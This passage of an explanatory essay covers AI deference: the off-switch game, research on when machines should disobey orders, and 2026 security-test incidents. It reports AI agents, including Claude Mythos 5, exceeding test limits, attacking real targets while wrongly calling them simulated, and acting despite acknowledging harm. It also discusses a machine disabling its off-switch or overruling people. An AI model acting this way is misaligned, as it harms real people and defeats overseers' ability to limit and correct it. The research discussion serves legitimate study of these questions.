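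The game also assumes that the machine can learn what the person wants only from whether she switches it off, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. If the machine could learn this in another way, it might do best to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

The game also leaves out any duty to defer regardless of the odds. It compares only results, but people often give someone the last word for other reasons. A patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon correctly believes would help her. A general obeys an elected government that knows less about war than he does. A machine with such a duty would ask the shop's owner even at p = 0.99, and accept the loss of 0.9 that the table implies. Its developers would not need to make it uncertain, but they would have to make it follow the rule in exactly the cases where its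 own estimates favour breaking it.

Designers could also make human control part of the machine's goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses a machine that tries to preserve people's power to achieve their own goals. Because it allows for human mistakes, it has a reason to ask for confirmation. It would also commit in advance to how it responds to commands, since people can plan better if they know how it will react. So far these are predictions from a mathematical model.

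### The cost of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calculates what people lose if their machines always obey. In the paper's model, a person gives a machine one order after another. She knows what she wants but sometimes orders something else by mistake. The machine estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and does whatever best fits those preferences, even if that means disobeying the latest order.

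If a person never makes mistakes, the best possible machine obeys every order. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the best machine does better on average than one that always obeys, but only because it sometimes disobeys. As it learns her preferences, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. Disobedience eventually helps most with people who give the worst orders, but the machine takes longest to learn what they want because their orders reveal less about it.

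These results require the machine to have an accurate model of what a person might care about. Suppose a car's model of its owner includes journey time and fuel but not car sickness. When she asks for a longer, straighter road, the car treats this as a mistake and takes her over a winding mountain pass. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a machine whose model left out some of the person's concerns disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant concerns as well as the real ones, the machine obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. It is therefore safer for the model to include too many possible concerns than too few.

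They also tested a way for a machine to detect that its model is incomplete. The machine obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken by itself, makes sense under its model. If too many do not, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when the model was incomplete and did not worsen them in the long run when it was complete. The car in the example would detect that its model could not explain why its owner kept choosing straight roads, and would do as she asked.

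Milli and colleagues concluded that machines should eventually decide when to follow an order, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. Their simulated person had fixed preferences and made random mistakes, and they accept that real people aren't like that. Someone who always underestimates how long a job will take makes the same mistake every time, and a machine could easily take it for a preference. Even so, if machines become more reliable and people don't, more will be lost by having machines obey, and that will add to the competitive pressure on companies to hand over decisions.

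### Recklessness in the 2026 tests

During several security tests in 2026, AI agents exceeded their limits and acted against real people and organisations. The agents' developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have mostly treated this as a failure to stay within limits, rather than as machines deciding that people should no longer be in charge.

Anthropic examined four incidents involving its Claude models. It first described three of them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing this, despite considerable evidence against it. It also called the models reckless, meaning that they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. But it found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other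 agents or tried to evade oversight.

Those findings do not cover a further incident in AISI's own tests, where Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes this as a failure of alignment, which includes staying within the limits a model has been given. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. In many situations it attacked even though, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was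 most pronounced in Mythos 5.

A machine makes a considered decision to overrule someone when it recognises that the person has decided something, judges that the decision is wrong, and acts against it for that reason. In the off-switch game, this means comparing the person's chance of error with its own. A reckless agent never makes that comparison, and pursues its task by ignoring a limit that a person has set or finding an excuse to think the limit doesn't apply.

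Anthropic's experiments mostly point to recklessness. When it replayed one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the model's actions, the model went ahead much less often. In another experiment, a different model continued despite clearer signs that the harm would be real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If these models had concluded that people were wrong to limit them, learning that a limit existed would have given them little reason to stop. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers can't simply trust a model's account of its reasons. Anthropic said its initial claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude said.

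The two problems need different remedies. Clearer instructions, better training and tighter limits on access can all reduce recklessness, but clearer instructions would do little to restrain a machine that already understands what people want and has decided to overrule them. The off-switch game implies that a machine has more reason to overrule people deliberately as it becomes more reliable, but recklessness may become less common as machines become more capable. In one of Anthropic's recreations, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in the real world.
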